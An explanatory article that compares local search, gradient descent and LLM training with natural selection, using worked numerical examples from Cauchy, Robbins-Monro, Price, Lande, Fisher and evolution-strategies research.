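# Hill climbing and gradient descent in machine learning: what the optimisation principle does and does not tell us about trained systems

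## How hill climbing and gradient descent produce a learned model

Hill climbing and gradient descent improve a solution in small steps. Both start from a candidate, often a random one, and repeatedly move to a slightly better one nearby. Computer scientists call them local search methods because each move depends only on information about the current candidate's neighbourhood. Nearly every modern AI system, including the large language models behind chatbots, gets its abilities from this kind of search over the numbers inside a neural network.

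Biologists often describe natural selection as a similar kind of search, and people on several sides of the debate about AI use this comparison in their arguments. Some conclude that a network found by mere hill climbing cannot do much. Others use evolution's history to predict what trained networks will be able to do, or what goals they will have. Both conclusions depend on assumptions about how far such a search determines the properties of what it produces.

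### Objectives, neighbourhoods and plateaus

Every local search needs a score to improve, called its objective. Machine-learning researchers usually write the objective as a loss to be minimised or a reward to be maximised. Fitness is the biological counterpart. Minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative, so researchers switch between describing the search as climbing and as descending without notice.

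In a neural network, each candidate is a setting of the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the network uses to multiply and shift the signals passing through it. A setting's neighbourhood is every setting within one small change of it, and the designer of the search decides what counts as small. Plotting the loss as a height above every possible setting gives a surface with hills and valleys, called the loss landscape. A local optimum is a setting that no small change improves, although a distant setting may be better. The global optimum is the best setting of all. A plateau is a flat region of the surface, where comparing a setting with its neighbours does not show which way to move.

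Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) gave an early account of hill climbing as a tool for learning machines. It describes a black box with many adjustable inputs and one output to maximise. The machine explores around the current setting, moves in the direction of steepest ascent, and repeats until the output stops improving. Minsky worried less about false peaks than about plateaus, which he called "mesas", because on hard problems a small change to a parameter usually either does nothing or changes performance drastically. He also doubted that hill climbing, or any other single mechanism, would produce an efficient general problem-solver.

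### One parameter, two methods

Suppose a model y = wx, with one parameter w, is fitted to a single data point, x = 2 and y = 6. The model predicts 2w at that point, so the loss, taken as the squared error, is L(w) = (2w − 6)², which is zero at w = 3. The search starts at w = 0, where the loss is 36.

Hill climbing with steps of 0.5 compares the loss at the two neighbouring values of w. The loss rises to 49 at w = −0.5 and falls to 25 at w = 0.5, so the search moves to 0.5 and repeats the comparison. After six moves it reaches w = 3, where both neighbours have a higher loss, and stops.

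Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss instead of trial moves. The derivative of L is 8w − 24. At w = 0 it equals −24, so for a very small increase in w, the loss falls by about 24 times that increase. The method multiplies the slope by a step size, or learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.05, the first move increases w by 0.05 × 24 = 1.2.

| Move | Hill climbing: w | Loss | Gradient descent: w | Loss |
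|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 1.2 | 12.96 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 16 | 1.92 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 9 | 2.352 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.611 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.767 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.860 | 0.08 |

Gradient descent takes large steps where the slope is steep and smaller ones as it flattens, so it approaches 3 without reaching it exactly. Hill climbing reaches 3 only because 3 is a multiple of the step size, 0.5. With steps of 0.4, the search would stop at w = 2.8, because the next setting, 3.2, has the same loss of 0.16. The loss curve is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, so the false optimum at 2.8 comes entirely from the choice of neighbourhood.

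The step size, η, matters even more for gradient descent. Each move multiplies the remaining distance to 3 by (1 − 8η). When η = 0.05, that factor is 0.6, and the distance shrinks from 3 to 1.8 to 1.08. When η = 0.125, the factor is zero and one move reaches 3. When η = 0.25, the factor is −1 and w jumps between 0 and 6 forever. Above 0.25, the search diverges. With η = 0.3, for example, w goes from 0 to 7.2, then −2.88, then 11.232, moving further from 3 each time. Unlike hill climbing, plain gradient descent does not check whether a move has lowered the loss.

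### Many parameters and backpropagation

A network has a slope for each of its parameters, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent changes all the parameters at once, each in proportion to its slope.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in October 1847, according to Lemaréchal (2012), *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*. Cauchy wanted to compute the orbit of a heavenly body, a problem with six unknowns. He proposed writing each equation as an expression equal to zero and adding up the squares of these expressions, so that the sum is zero exactly when every equation holds. He would then lower the sum by subtracting from each unknown a small multiple θ of its derivative. If the derivatives are X, Y, Z and so on, this step lowers the sum by approximately θ(X² + Y² + Z² + …). That amount is positive unless every derivative is zero, so a small enough step lowers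 the sum in every other case. Cauchy only sketched why repeated steps should converge, and promised a fuller paper that, Lemaréchal notes, does not seem to exist.

The slopes are hard to obtain in practice. One way is to change a single parameter slightly, run the network again, note how the loss changed, and repeat this for each of the other parameters. Minsky considered the great virtue of hill climbing to be that this effort grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, but a model with a billion parameters would still need about a billion runs for one step. He also mentioned a way to treat all the parameters together, which is to add random noise to each of them and correlate the noise with the output. Evolution strategies (ES), a modern relative of this method, add random noise to the parameters, score the resulting variants, and move towards those that scored well, without computing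 gradients.

Backpropagation computes every slope with one forward run of the network and one backward sweep. It uses the chain rule of calculus. If a weight affects an intermediate value, and that value affects the loss, then the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is the product of the slopes along the way. For example, a network with two weights in series could have h = ux and y = vh, with input x = 2, target 6, and current weights u = 1 and v = 2.

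- Forward, the network computes h = 2 and y = 4, and the loss is (4 − 6)² = 4.
- Backward, the slope of the loss with respect to the output y is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4.
- The slope for v is that −4 times h, which gives −8.
- The slope with respect to h is −4 times v, also −8, and multiplying it by x gives the slope for u, −16.

The backward sweep computes the −4 once and uses it for both weights. In a deep network this reuse saves a great deal of computation, because all the weights in the early layers affect the loss through the same later values.

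Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) report in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the backward method computes a full gradient with less than six times the computation of evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times, however many parameters there are. When they timed the methods on a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables, nudging the variables one by one took almost 29 times as long as a single evaluation, compared with about twice as long for the backward method. The backward method needs more memory, however, because the computer has to keep intermediate values from the forward run until the backward sweep uses them.

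According to Baydin and colleagues, Seppo Linnainmaa described the method in 1970, Paul Werbos treated it more formally in 1974, and others reinvented it before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). That paper drew attention for the behaviour of the hidden units, the ones between input and output. Training adjusted their weights until the units represented useful features of the task. The way a network encodes information in the activity of its units is called its internal representation, and training produces it without anyone having to design it.

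*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), a longer report by the same three researchers, describes a small network trained on exclusive-or, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network without hidden units cannot do this. In one run, after 558 passes through the four possible cases, the single hidden unit switched on only when neither input was on. Rumelhart and colleagues had drawn a different solution that also gives the right answers, in which the hidden unit detects that both inputs are on.

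Their experiments also showed the step-size trade-off. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, trained exclusive-or networks with eight hidden units, which needed on average about 450 presentations at a learning rate of 0.1 and 68 at 0.75. Above 0.75, learning became unstable. The method also requires units with usable slopes. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. This is Minsky's mesa problem again, and the three avoided it by using a smooth S-shaped curve. They acknowledged that their procedure was "bound by all of the problems of any hill climbing procedure", including local optima, though they rarely met one in practice.

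### Stochastic gradient descent and its descendants

The loss of a real network is an average over many examples, so computing the exact gradient requires running the network on all of them before every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random sample, called a mini-batch, before each step. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, explain the advantage with a data set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. The exact gradient takes ten times as much computation as it would on the smaller set and points in the same direction, while a mini-batch estimate takes no more computation than before. Real data sets seldom contain exact copies, but they contain many similar examples.

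Estimating the slope from a sample makes the steps noisy. Suppose the toy data set gains a second point, x = 2 and y = 10, which w = 5 fits exactly. The average loss is now lowest at w = 4. At w = 0, both points give a slope in the right direction, so it hardly matters which one is sampled. Between w = 3 and w = 5, their slopes have opposite signs. From w = 4, with a step size of 0.05, sampling the first point moves w to 3.6 and sampling the second moves it to 4.4, so with a fixed step size the search never settles.

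Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, had addressed a related problem. An experimenter wants to find the level x at which a response averages some target α, such as the dose at which half of the subjects respond, but each trial gives only a noisy reading y. After trial n, the experimenter changes x by aₙ(α − y), where the multiplier aₙ shrinks roughly like 1/n. The multipliers shrink fast enough for the noise to average out, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, so x can reach the right level even from a bad starting point. Robbins and Monro proved that x converges to that level under certain conditions, such as a response that rises steadily with x. If the target is zero and the noisy reading is a slope computed from a random sample, their rule is SGD.

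The optimiser is the rule that turns such measurements into parameter changes, and developers rarely train large models with plain SGD. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each parameter its own effective step size. Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed Muon in 2024. It keeps a running average of the gradients for a whole matrix of weights and then approximately orthogonalises that average (*Navigating LLM Valley*, 2026), which makes the size of the update more even across the matrix's directions. According to *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026), the most capable language models with disclosed optimisers were all trained with Muon, a variant of it, or AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

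### From next-token prediction to a language model

A large language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model is trained to predict the next token. Developers collect text, split it into tokens, and run the network on it. At each position, the network has access only to the preceding tokens. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

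The loss at one position is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If p was 1, the loss is 0. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 0.01, it is 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all positions. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) mentions a speed contest in which programmers train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, until its loss on a collection of web text reaches 3.28. This loss corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 27 for the correct token.

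The network assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token actually came next. If the token that came next had a probability of 0.2, its slope is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the score of the token that occurred and lowers the others, most of all the wrong tokens with the highest probabilities. Backpropagation uses these slopes to compute the slope for every weight in the network. *MeqMuon* (2026), a paper on a refinement of Muon, expresses pretraining in one line as the minimisation of a training loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters.

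The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens of text and other media, in batches of 100.6 million tokens, which works out to roughly 447,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there until the model had processed 28 trillion tokens, and then fell to a tenth of that value. This final decrease resembles Robbins and Monro's shrinking multipliers. DeepSeek combined several optimisers in this run. For the earlier model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it used Muon for most of the parameters and AdamW for the rest.

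A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. Further training, called post-training, makes it more useful. Developers commonly start with more next-token prediction on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and receives a reward for each. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs the tests for a piece of code, or from a second network that predicts which response people would prefer.

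A checker's verdict has no slope with respect to the weights, so backpropagation cannot pass through it. The usual solution is to compute the slope of the log-probability that the model assigned to each response, and multiply it by the response's reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and only the second attempt is correct. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The update raises the probability of the second response with a multiplier of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each of the others with a multiplier of 0.25. If all four attempts fail, every multiplier is zero, so the search is on a plateau and the model learns nothing from that step. As in pretraining, an optimiser uses gradients to make small changes to the same parameters, but the text the model learns from now comes from its own attempts.

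### Objective, optimiser, architecture, data and trained system

Arguments about trained networks often slide between five things that are easy to tell apart in the toy example.

| | Toy example | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Squared error | Cross-entropy on the next token, later a reward |
| Optimiser | Hill climbing, or gradient descent with step size 0.05 | Typically AdamW or Muon |
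| Architecture | The form y = wx | The arrangement of layers and connections |
| Data | The point (2, 6) | Trillions of tokens, later a set of tasks |
| Trained system | Multiplication by 3 | The network with its final weights |

Hill climbing describes the optimiser. The trained system in the toy example multiplies numbers by 3, which involves no hill climbing. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and how it processes a question depends on what those weights compute. That computation could be a crude association or an elaborate procedure, and we can't tell which from the name of the training method.

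The other rows can also vary independently. With the same objective, optimiser and architecture, replacing the point (2, 6) with (2, 10) produces a system that multiplies by 5. The architecture sets limits that no optimiser can overcome. A line of the form y = wx always passes through the origin, so it cannot fit both (1, 4) and (2, 6), whereas y = wx + b fits them exactly with w = 2 and b = 2. Choosing an objective also does not guarantee that the optimiser reaches its minimum. Do and colleagues proved that, for almost every batch size, Muon fails to converge to the best setting on a simple one-parameter problem with lopsided data, however many steps it takes. Larger batches reduce the remaining error.

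Even the lowest possible training loss measures only how well a model fits the training data. Bottou and colleagues distinguish the average loss on the training examples, which developers can compute, from the expected loss on all cases that the same source might produce, which they can only estimate. Performance on cases outside the training data is called generalisation. The rule y = 3x fits the point (2, 6), but y = x + 4 and y = x² + 2 fit it equally well, and at x = 10 the three rules give 30, 14 and 102. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one such solution rather than another. In the toy example, this bias comes entirely from the architecture, which rules out the other two formulas in advance. A large network can represent a vast number of rules that agree on its training data, so the optimiser and the random starting weights can also influence which one it learns.

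## How closely natural selection resembles gradient descent

A step of gradient descent changes a network's parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss. Under certain conditions, natural selection changes a population's average traits in proportion to the slope of fitness. Population geneticists derive this from an equation that George Price published in 1970, which tracks how many descendants each type of individual leaves and what those descendants are like.

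### The Price equation

Suppose that type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of a population and has the trait value zᵢ, such as a height. In the next generation, its descendants make up a fraction qᵢ′ and have an average trait value of zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The relative fitness of the type, wᵢ, is the ratio qᵢ′/qᵢ. The population's average trait value was Σqᵢzᵢ and is now Σqᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), so it has changed by

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

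Since qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ and the average relative fitness is always 1, this is the same as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the selection term, the change that occurs because some types become more common. The expectation E(wΔz) is the transmission term, the change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents.

For example, in a population of plants that clone themselves, half might be 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 14 cm tall and leave three. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. Three quarters of the next generation are tall, so the average height rises from 12 to 13 cm, which matches the covariance of 1 cm between relative fitness and height. If every offspring grew 0.4 cm shorter than its parent, the transmission term would be −0.4 cm and the average would rise by only 0.6 cm.

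The equation is true of any population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) extends it to sexual species by crediting each parent with its genetic share of the offspring.

### Lande's equation and missing variation

The covariance between a trait and fitness equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. In the plants, height has a variance of 4 and relative fitness rises by 0.25 per centimetre, so the covariance is again 1. The selection term therefore has the form of a gradient step, with the trait's variance in the population as the step size.

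Russell Lande's equation, from the 1970s, applies this to many traits at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ

The selection gradient β lists the slope of relative fitness with respect to each trait while the others stay fixed. G is the genetic covariance matrix, with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and measures of how strongly pairs of traits vary together in its other entries. G excludes variation that offspring do not inherit, such as extra height from a sunny spot.

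Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, gives a short derivation of Lande's equation from Price's. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the transmission term disappears. If the population is tightly clustered, fitness is approximately linear near the average traits, and the selection term becomes the covariance matrix G times the gradient of log fitness. Lande's equation is then gradient ascent on log fitness, except that G can change the length and direction of each step.

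An example with two traits shows how much this exception matters. Suppose β = (0.1, 0.5), so that fitness rises five times as steeply with the second trait as with the first.

| Heritable variation | G | Change in the two averages |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits vary independently | [1, 0; 0, 1] | +0.1, +0.5 |
| Only the first trait varies | [2, 0; 0, 0] | +0.2, 0 |
| High values of one trait accompany low values of the other | [2, −1; −1, 1] | −0.3, +0.4 |

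When the two traits vary independently, the population moves exactly as plain gradient ascent would with a step size of 1. When the second trait does not vary, the population cannot respond to selection on it, even though that is the stronger of the two pressures. When the traits vary in opposite directions, the first declines even though selection favours an increase, because individuals with a high second trait tend to have a low first one. Gradient descent can change any weight whose slope is not zero, even if no network with a different value of that weight has ever existed.

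Real populations show signs of this restriction. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* recounts Dolph Schluter's work on three-spined sticklebacks, which suggested that newly diverging populations evolve close to the direction in which they have most genetic variation, instead of the direction of greatest improvement. Mutation and drift also alter the orientation of G unpredictably within tens to hundreds of generations, according to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*. Lande's equation predicts a population's path less reliably than the update rule predicts a network's. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* reports that biologists often observe no change in heritable traits under selection, or a change in the opposite direction, because of correlations with unmeasured traits.

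### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection and the common optimisers into one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for a population's average traits or a network's parameters. The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales the step and changes its direction, as G does. The bias b covers changes from other sources, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and is unrelated to inductive bias. The last term, ξ, is noise.

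| Process | Metric M | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of the traits | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Plain gradient descent | The same step size in every direction | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the local curvature | None |
| Adam | A separate scale for each parameter, based on past gradients | Momentum |

Frank describes the law as a notation for dividing change into terms, "not an empirical hypothesis." The derivation defines relative fitness as whatever ratio of new to old frequencies occurred, fits a line to it, and assigns the remaining change to the other terms, so no observation could contradict the law. A population going extinct satisfies it as well as a thriving one. The law shows exactly where two processes differ, but the fact that both fit it is no reason to expect them to find the same solutions.

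Grimmer's *Direct From Darwin* (2026) makes a related criticism, calling the framework "taxonomic rather than generative". It can label the parts of an optimiser, but it does not show whether any biological mechanism could carry that optimiser out. According to Vanchurin's analysis, which learning algorithm evolution most resembles depends on how the genetic covariance relates to the covariance of the noise in evolutionary change. One relation would correspond to SGD and another to something like Adam, but biologists have never measured the noise covariance directly.

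### Why evolution strategies follow a gradient

Evolution strategies provide a more substantial link, because here a procedure of random variation and scoring turns out to estimate a gradient. ES starts from parameters θ and draws n random vectors ε₁ to εₙ from a standard normal distribution. It scores each variant θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise, and then makes the update

θ ← θ + (α/nσ) Σ R(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ

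where R is the reward and α is a learning rate. Each random vector pulls the parameters in its own direction, in proportion to the reward it earned.

To find where this leads on average, let J(θ) be the average reward of all the variants that the noise could produce around θ. Then:

- J(θ) = ∫R(x)p(x)dx, where p is the normal density centred on θ with standard deviation σ.
- Moving θ shifts the density p but leaves R(x) unchanged, so the slope of J depends only on the slope of p.
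- The slope of p equals p times the slope of ln p, and for a normal density the slope of ln p with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which is ε/σ.
- Therefore ∇J = E[R(θ + σε)ε]/σ.

The sum in the update, divided by nσ, is a sample estimate of this expectation, so the average step follows the gradient of J. The calculation never uses the slope of R. The same technique lets reinforcement learning work with a reward from a checker.

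In the earlier toy example, the loss was (2w − 6)² and the search started at w = 0. If the reward is the negative loss, σ is 0.1 and the two noise values are 1 and −1, the variants score −33.64 and −38.44. The estimated slope of the reward is (−33.64 + 38.44)/(2 × 0.1) = 24, which matches the value found by calculus.

ES climbs the smoothed reward J, which can differ greatly from R. Suppose the reward is 0 below θ = 3 and 1 above it. At θ = 2 the slope of R is zero, so a gradient method would get stuck. With σ = 1, about 16% of the variants land beyond the step, and J has a slope of 0.24. With σ = 0.1, the step is ten standard deviations away and practically no variant reaches it, so J is almost flat there too.

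In ES, the covariance between the variants' rewards and their parameters is σ²∇J. If the rewards are positive, dividing by their average turns them into relative fitnesses, and the result is Lande's equation with the same variance, σ², in every direction. Grimmer points out that a normally distributed population also climbs a smoothed landscape, because its spread averages out small bumps in fitness. ES, which researchers have since applied to language models, draws fresh noise at every step, whereas a natural population is limited to the variation it already has. Frank notes that strong selection uses up variation in the direction it favours.

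### Mutation and selection as noisy gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simpler procedure with one network instead of a population. Each step mutates the network by adding an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the loss U does not rise, the procedure keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise returns to the previous weights. A larger β makes the procedure less likely to accept a given rise in loss, and an infinite β makes it ordinary hill climbing.

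Over a small enough distance, any smooth loss looks like a uniform slope, so whether a mutant survives depends only on how far it moved up or down that slope. Sideways movements are equally likely to survive in either direction, so they cancel on average. When β is finite, the average step is −(βσ²/2)∇U, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Individual runs scatter around this path like gradient descent with added random noise. When β is infinite, which is the hill-climbing case, only the downhill half of the mutants survives. The average step is then σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, in the same direction as gradient descent, but its length does not depend on the steepness of the slope.

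The proof is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, so Whitelam and colleagues tested it with mutations of finite size. They trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine curve. Individual hill-climbing runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs approximated it, though the largest weights differed somewhat. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. At a finite β of 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still followed it.

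As mutations grow, the runs become noisier and eventually even their average departs from gradient descent's path, although the procedure can still learn. With still larger mutations, it learns nothing in any practical amount of time. The result also does not cover evolutionary methods in which networks exchange information or mutations change the architecture.

Natural selection and gradient descent can follow equivalent paths on average but need very different amounts of computation. In the network with 7,489 parameters, a typical mutation moves the weights a distance of about 87σ, since it changes all of them at once. A surviving mutation in the hill-climbing case moves them only 0.8σ downhill on average, less than 1% of that distance. Backpropagation finds the downhill direction with the computation needed to run the network a few times.

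Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a similar limit for a method that tries many random changes and takes the best. As the number of trials grows and the permitted change shrinks, the method's step converges to the SGD step. They also give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a chosen angle of the gradient. For 60 degrees, the chance is one in three with two parameters and about one in 20 million with 100.

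These results concern algorithms and do not by themselves show how closely biological evolution resembles gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from statistical physics, where β is an inverse temperature. Grimmer considers the result mathematically sound but "scientifically inert for the evolutionary biologist", because no population has such a temperature. The method of Kucharavy and colleagues is closer to population genetics, but it still assumes strong selection, a single copy of each gene, and mutations rare enough for each to spread or vanish before the next one arrives.

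### Recombination, drift and changing environments

Sexual reproduction reshuffles the genome every generation. Training a single network by gradient descent involves no such recombination, since each step makes a small change to the current parameters. Recombination can break up useful combinations of genes. For example, two gene variants, A and B, might be useful only together. In a species with one copy of each gene, if a carrier of both mates with a carrier of neither and the genes assort independently, only a quarter of the offspring inherit the pair. An asexual parent would pass the pair to all its offspring, barring mutation. Recombination can also bring together useful variants from separate lineages, whereas asexual lineages cannot combine their variants and must compete instead.

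Drift is change in a population caused by chance in which individuals survive and reproduce. In an example from Kucharavy and colleagues, a forest fire kills every deer with a useful mutation. SGD is also noisy, but its noise comes from the choice of training examples. If a network fits every example exactly under a squared-error loss, every mini-batch gives a gradient of zero and SGD stops. Drift continues even at a fitness peak, because chance still affects which members of a finite population reproduce.

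Grimmer shows that the noise can be made to match genetic drift under restricted conditions. In an asexual population, a researcher can follow one lineage at a time and represent drift as noise whose size depends on the mutation rate and on changes in the lineage's variance. With this noise, SGD and several relatives of Newton's method become valid simulations of Darwinian evolution, as does Adam if its momentum term is changed. The proof assumes that mutation is equally likely in every direction and that an organism's fitness does not depend on how common other types are.

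A species' environment can also change as it evolves. The climate may shift, and its predators, parasites and competitors are evolving too. In ordinary pretraining, successive mini-batches give slightly different losses, but they are samples from a collection of text that the developers chose, so training minimises the same average loss function throughout.

### Fisher's theorem and why average fitness can fall

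Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection states that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. It is the biological counterpart of Cauchy's argument that a small enough gradient step lowers the loss.

The proof Gardner presents applies the selection term of Price's equation to fitness itself. An individual's relative fitness w is the sum of a heritable part g and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with g, so the selection term for g, Cov(w, g), equals the variance of g. In the plant example, if the difference in offspring numbers is fully heritable, this variance is 0.25. The average of the original relative fitness values rises from 1 to 1.25 as the tall plants come to make up three quarters of the population.

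Price established that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly. Fisher assigned everything else, including selection's effects on the conditions that individuals face, to what he called "deterioration of the environment". Biologists had long taken the theorem to mean that average fitness rises from one generation to the next, and had rejected it when simple models showed that average fitness can fall.

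Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give a model in which selection can lower average fitness. Type A has fitness V − ap, where p is its frequency, so its fitness falls as it becomes more common. Type B has a constant fitness of V(1 − s). With V = 1, a = 0.5 and s = 0.2, A is fitter than B until p reaches 0.4, so selection raises A's frequency to that level. Average fitness peaks at 0.82 when p = 0.2, then falls to 0.80 as p rises to 0.4.

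| Frequency of A | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.820 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.815 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |

When type A is rare, it is fitter than type B, so it spreads. Average fitness peaks when A reaches a frequency of 0.2, but A is still fitter than B there and continues to spread until its frequency is 0.4, when average fitness is back at its starting level. Fisher's theorem holds throughout, since genetic variance contributes a small increase in average fitness at every moment until the two types are equally fit. Beyond 0.2, the harm that additional A individuals do to one another outweighs this increase.

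A population can therefore be under constant selection without its average fitness rising over the long run. If fitness means population growth, average fitness cannot rise indefinitely, because the population would become impossibly large. Fisher expected the two effects to roughly balance. In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, he considered evolution in "associated organisms" probably more important than changes in climate.

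Researchers still disagree about the value of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which describes only part of the change in mean fitness. According to *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, most mathematical population geneticists accept that the theorem is true but think that its biological significance has yet to be found. Gardner argues that its partial scope makes it important, because it isolates the process that produces adaptation. If selfish individuals outcompete generous ones, the theorem correctly implies that selection favours selfishness, even though the population as a whole does worse.

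Gradient descent on a fixed loss has no second effect to offset the first, so a small enough step lowers the loss. The contrast with natural selection is weaker in self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself, because each improvement also makes the opponents stronger.

### An objective that nobody wrote down

Developers write down a loss before training and can compute it for any setting of the weights, including settings that no network has ever had. Nobody specifies a fitness function for natural selection. Biologists work out which traits made a difference after individuals have lived, reproduced and died. Frank describes this as a contrast between deduction and induction. An algorithm calculates the next state from a known rule, while biologists have to infer the rule from a population's past states.

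Biologists had to work hard to identify a suitable objective for evolution, even in hindsight. An individual's own reproductive success is not suitable when relatives affect one another. Selection can favour an act that leaves the actor with C fewer offspring and a relative with B more, provided that rB is greater than C, where r measures their genetic relatedness. For full siblings r is usually one half, so the relative must gain more than twice as many offspring as the actor loses. Gardner therefore describes organisms as apparently designed to maximise inclusive fitness, which is an individual's own fitness, excluding the effects of others on it, plus its effects on its relatives' fitness, weighted by relatedness. This matters for any argument from evolution to the goals of trained systems, because the training loss is written explicitly in code, while biologists had to reconstruct evolution's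 objective.

### Does SGD count as cumulative selection?

Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, and selection can only act on the variants that happen to appear. Leslie Valiant's model of evolution as a form of learning has the same restriction. In gradient descent, backpropagation uses the loss to calculate how to change the parameters, so each step is directed before the changed model is tested.

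In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) counts SGD as a case of cumulative selection, a category intended to be broader than Darwinian evolution. Cumulative selection requires that features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that a state last about as long as the states shortly before it. It doesn't require reproduction or a population. In SGD, random mini-batches make the weights vary. Weight settings near an optimum persist because their gradients are small, and a small learning rate keeps each state similar to the last.

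Such a category is worth defining because the processes in it are much faster than random guessing. Arthur gives the example of finding a 23-letter phrase at one guess per second. Guessing the whole phrase at random would take about 10²⁵ years, while keeping each correct letter and guessing only the others would take about ten minutes. SGD and natural selection both build on partial successes in this way, so both can reach settings that random guessing would never find.

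Arthur acknowledges the objection that the gradient biases SGD's variation, but replies that including biased search does little harm, since selective breeding is biased too. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce but does not direct their mutations. The breeder also discards unwanted variants, while plain SGD produces one new setting at a time and keeps it even if the loss has risen.

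Arthur's definition also requires random variation. This excludes gradient descent on the full data set, which involves no randomness after the starting weights, but includes SGD on the same data. Yet at a small learning rate the two follow nearly the same path, and the gradient produces most of the improvement in both. SGD fits the category for questions about how a search can accumulate improvements, but not for questions about what undirected variation can achieve.

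Undirected variation can cross flat regions of a fitness landscape where a gradient method gets stuck. Grimmer describes a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors and drops to zero at the walls. A gradient method that starts in a corridor stays there because it has no slope to follow. In a large asexual population, mutation spreads variants along the corridors. Those that stray into the walls die, but descendants of the others eventually reach the exit and the higher fitness beyond it.

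## Why local search does not get stuck in large networks

For decades, many researchers expected gradient methods to get stuck in ordinary neural networks as well as in mazes like Grimmer's. They argued that hill climbing stops at the first local optimum it reaches and that a network's loss landscape is full of them. They thought larger networks would have even more, so gradient training might solve small problems but would fail on large ones.

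### Who expected training to fail

Minsky returned to the subject with Seymour Papert in the 1988 epilogue to *Perceptrons*, their book on the limits of simple networks. Rumelhart and colleagues had been optimistic about local minima. Minsky and Papert replied that backpropagation is only a way to compute a gradient, and that hill climbing "almost always became impractical for problems of larger sizes and complexities". One of their examples was a network that had learned to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on. It needed 2,825 passes through the 16 possible cases, or 45,200 trials, and they thought nobody could tell whether that was good or bad without knowing why it took so many.

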